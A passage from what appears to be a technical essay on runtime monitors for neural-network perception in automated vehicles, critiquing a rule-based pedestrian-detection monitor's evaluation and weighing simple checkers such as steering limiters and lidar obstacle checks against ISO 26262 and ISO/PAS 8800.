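means that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian less than 30 m away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software then turns the rule into a monitoring program. The monitor in their test used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time and under one megabyte of memory.

One study tested a monitor for a YOLOv4 detector in the CARLA simulator. The monitor checked that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead had a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In another 100 runs with heavy rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%).

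That percentage is much less informative than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. A correctly built monitor should catch every such failure by definition, so the result mainly shows that the software works as intended, and doesn't show how many dangerous perception errors the rule covers. The percentage is also imprecise, since 29 out of 31 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99%.

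In both missed cases, the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applies only to objects that the detector labels as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Strictly, the detector's output didn't break the rule in those runs, so it is unclear why they count as failures. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled a statue. But a monitor can check that rule only if it has the object's true label, which it lacks on the road.

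The monitor did better in a run where glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. It raised an alarm because a pedestrian who had been close to the car disappeared from the detections without leaving the area. Such a rule can catch some missed pedestrians, but only if the detector found them earlier, so it would miss someone who steps into view during the glare.

Yang and Wang argue that FAME suits ISO 26262 well. In their scheme, a level D function consists of a network that is hard to verify and a simple monitor that engineers can verify to level B. Their argument is incomplete. If the monitor takes one level B half of a level D requirement, the network must still meet level B for the other half. Each half must also be able to satisfy the requirement alone, and a monitor that depends on the detector's labels can't find a pedestrian by itself. Yang and Wang make a more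 modest claim about ISO/PAS 8800, which calls for monitoring during operation. FAME's records of broken rules would help with that, whether or not the monitor justifies a lower level for the network.

### The case for a simpler checker

The case for simple checkers is strongest when they don't need to perceive anything. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system. If it steers violently, even a driver with both hands on the wheel can't prevent an accident, so the hazard requires a level D safeguard. Engineers can provide one by limiting how hard the system may steer. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, and developers can use ordinary road tests to show that these are rare enough, for example one failure to stay in lane per 1,000 hours.

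The steering limiter is nearly an ideal independent monitor. It blocks every violent steering command, even when nobody foresaw the cause. It uses no images, so darkness, glare and strange objects don't affect it. It isn't trained, so it shares no training data with the network, and retraining the network doesn't make it less effective. It is also simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. They don't need to know how its errors correlate with the network's, because it doesn't miss the errors it is there to stop.

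Supporters of simple checkers can extend the argument to perception. Detecting that something solid is in the way is easier than identifying everything on the road, and it is often enough to decide whether a car should brake. A geometric lidar check can register an overturned truck as a large obstacle without recognising it as a truck, so it avoids a recognition failure that two networks trained on similar roads may share. When the check raises an alarm, engineers can tell exactly which condition was met, and a safety assessor can check the rule without examining millions of images.

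These are good reasons to put a simple checker in a car even if it catches only some errors, but they don't show that it catches most of them. An excessive steering command is recognizable whatever is on the road, but an object list that omits a pedestrian looks normal unless something else has detected the pedestrian. Simple checkers therefore protect better against errors that show in the output than against missed objects. A checker with its own sensor can do better, but the conventional lidar monitor of Terrosi and colleagues prevented at most about three quarters of simulated crashes, and its detection rate fell as the controllers improved.

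The lane-keeping example also relies on an attentive driver to deal with everything the limiter allows. Werling and colleagues say that this arrangement no longer works once the driver may look away, because the perception system itself then has to be highly reliable. Alarms that switch off a faulty function raise the same difficulty. *On the Application of ISO 26262* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle becomes safe when the faulty function switches off. That is true of a driver assistance system, but a car driving itself on a motorway must still perceive the road while it slows down. A simple checker therefore needs a second perception system good enough to bring the car to a stop.
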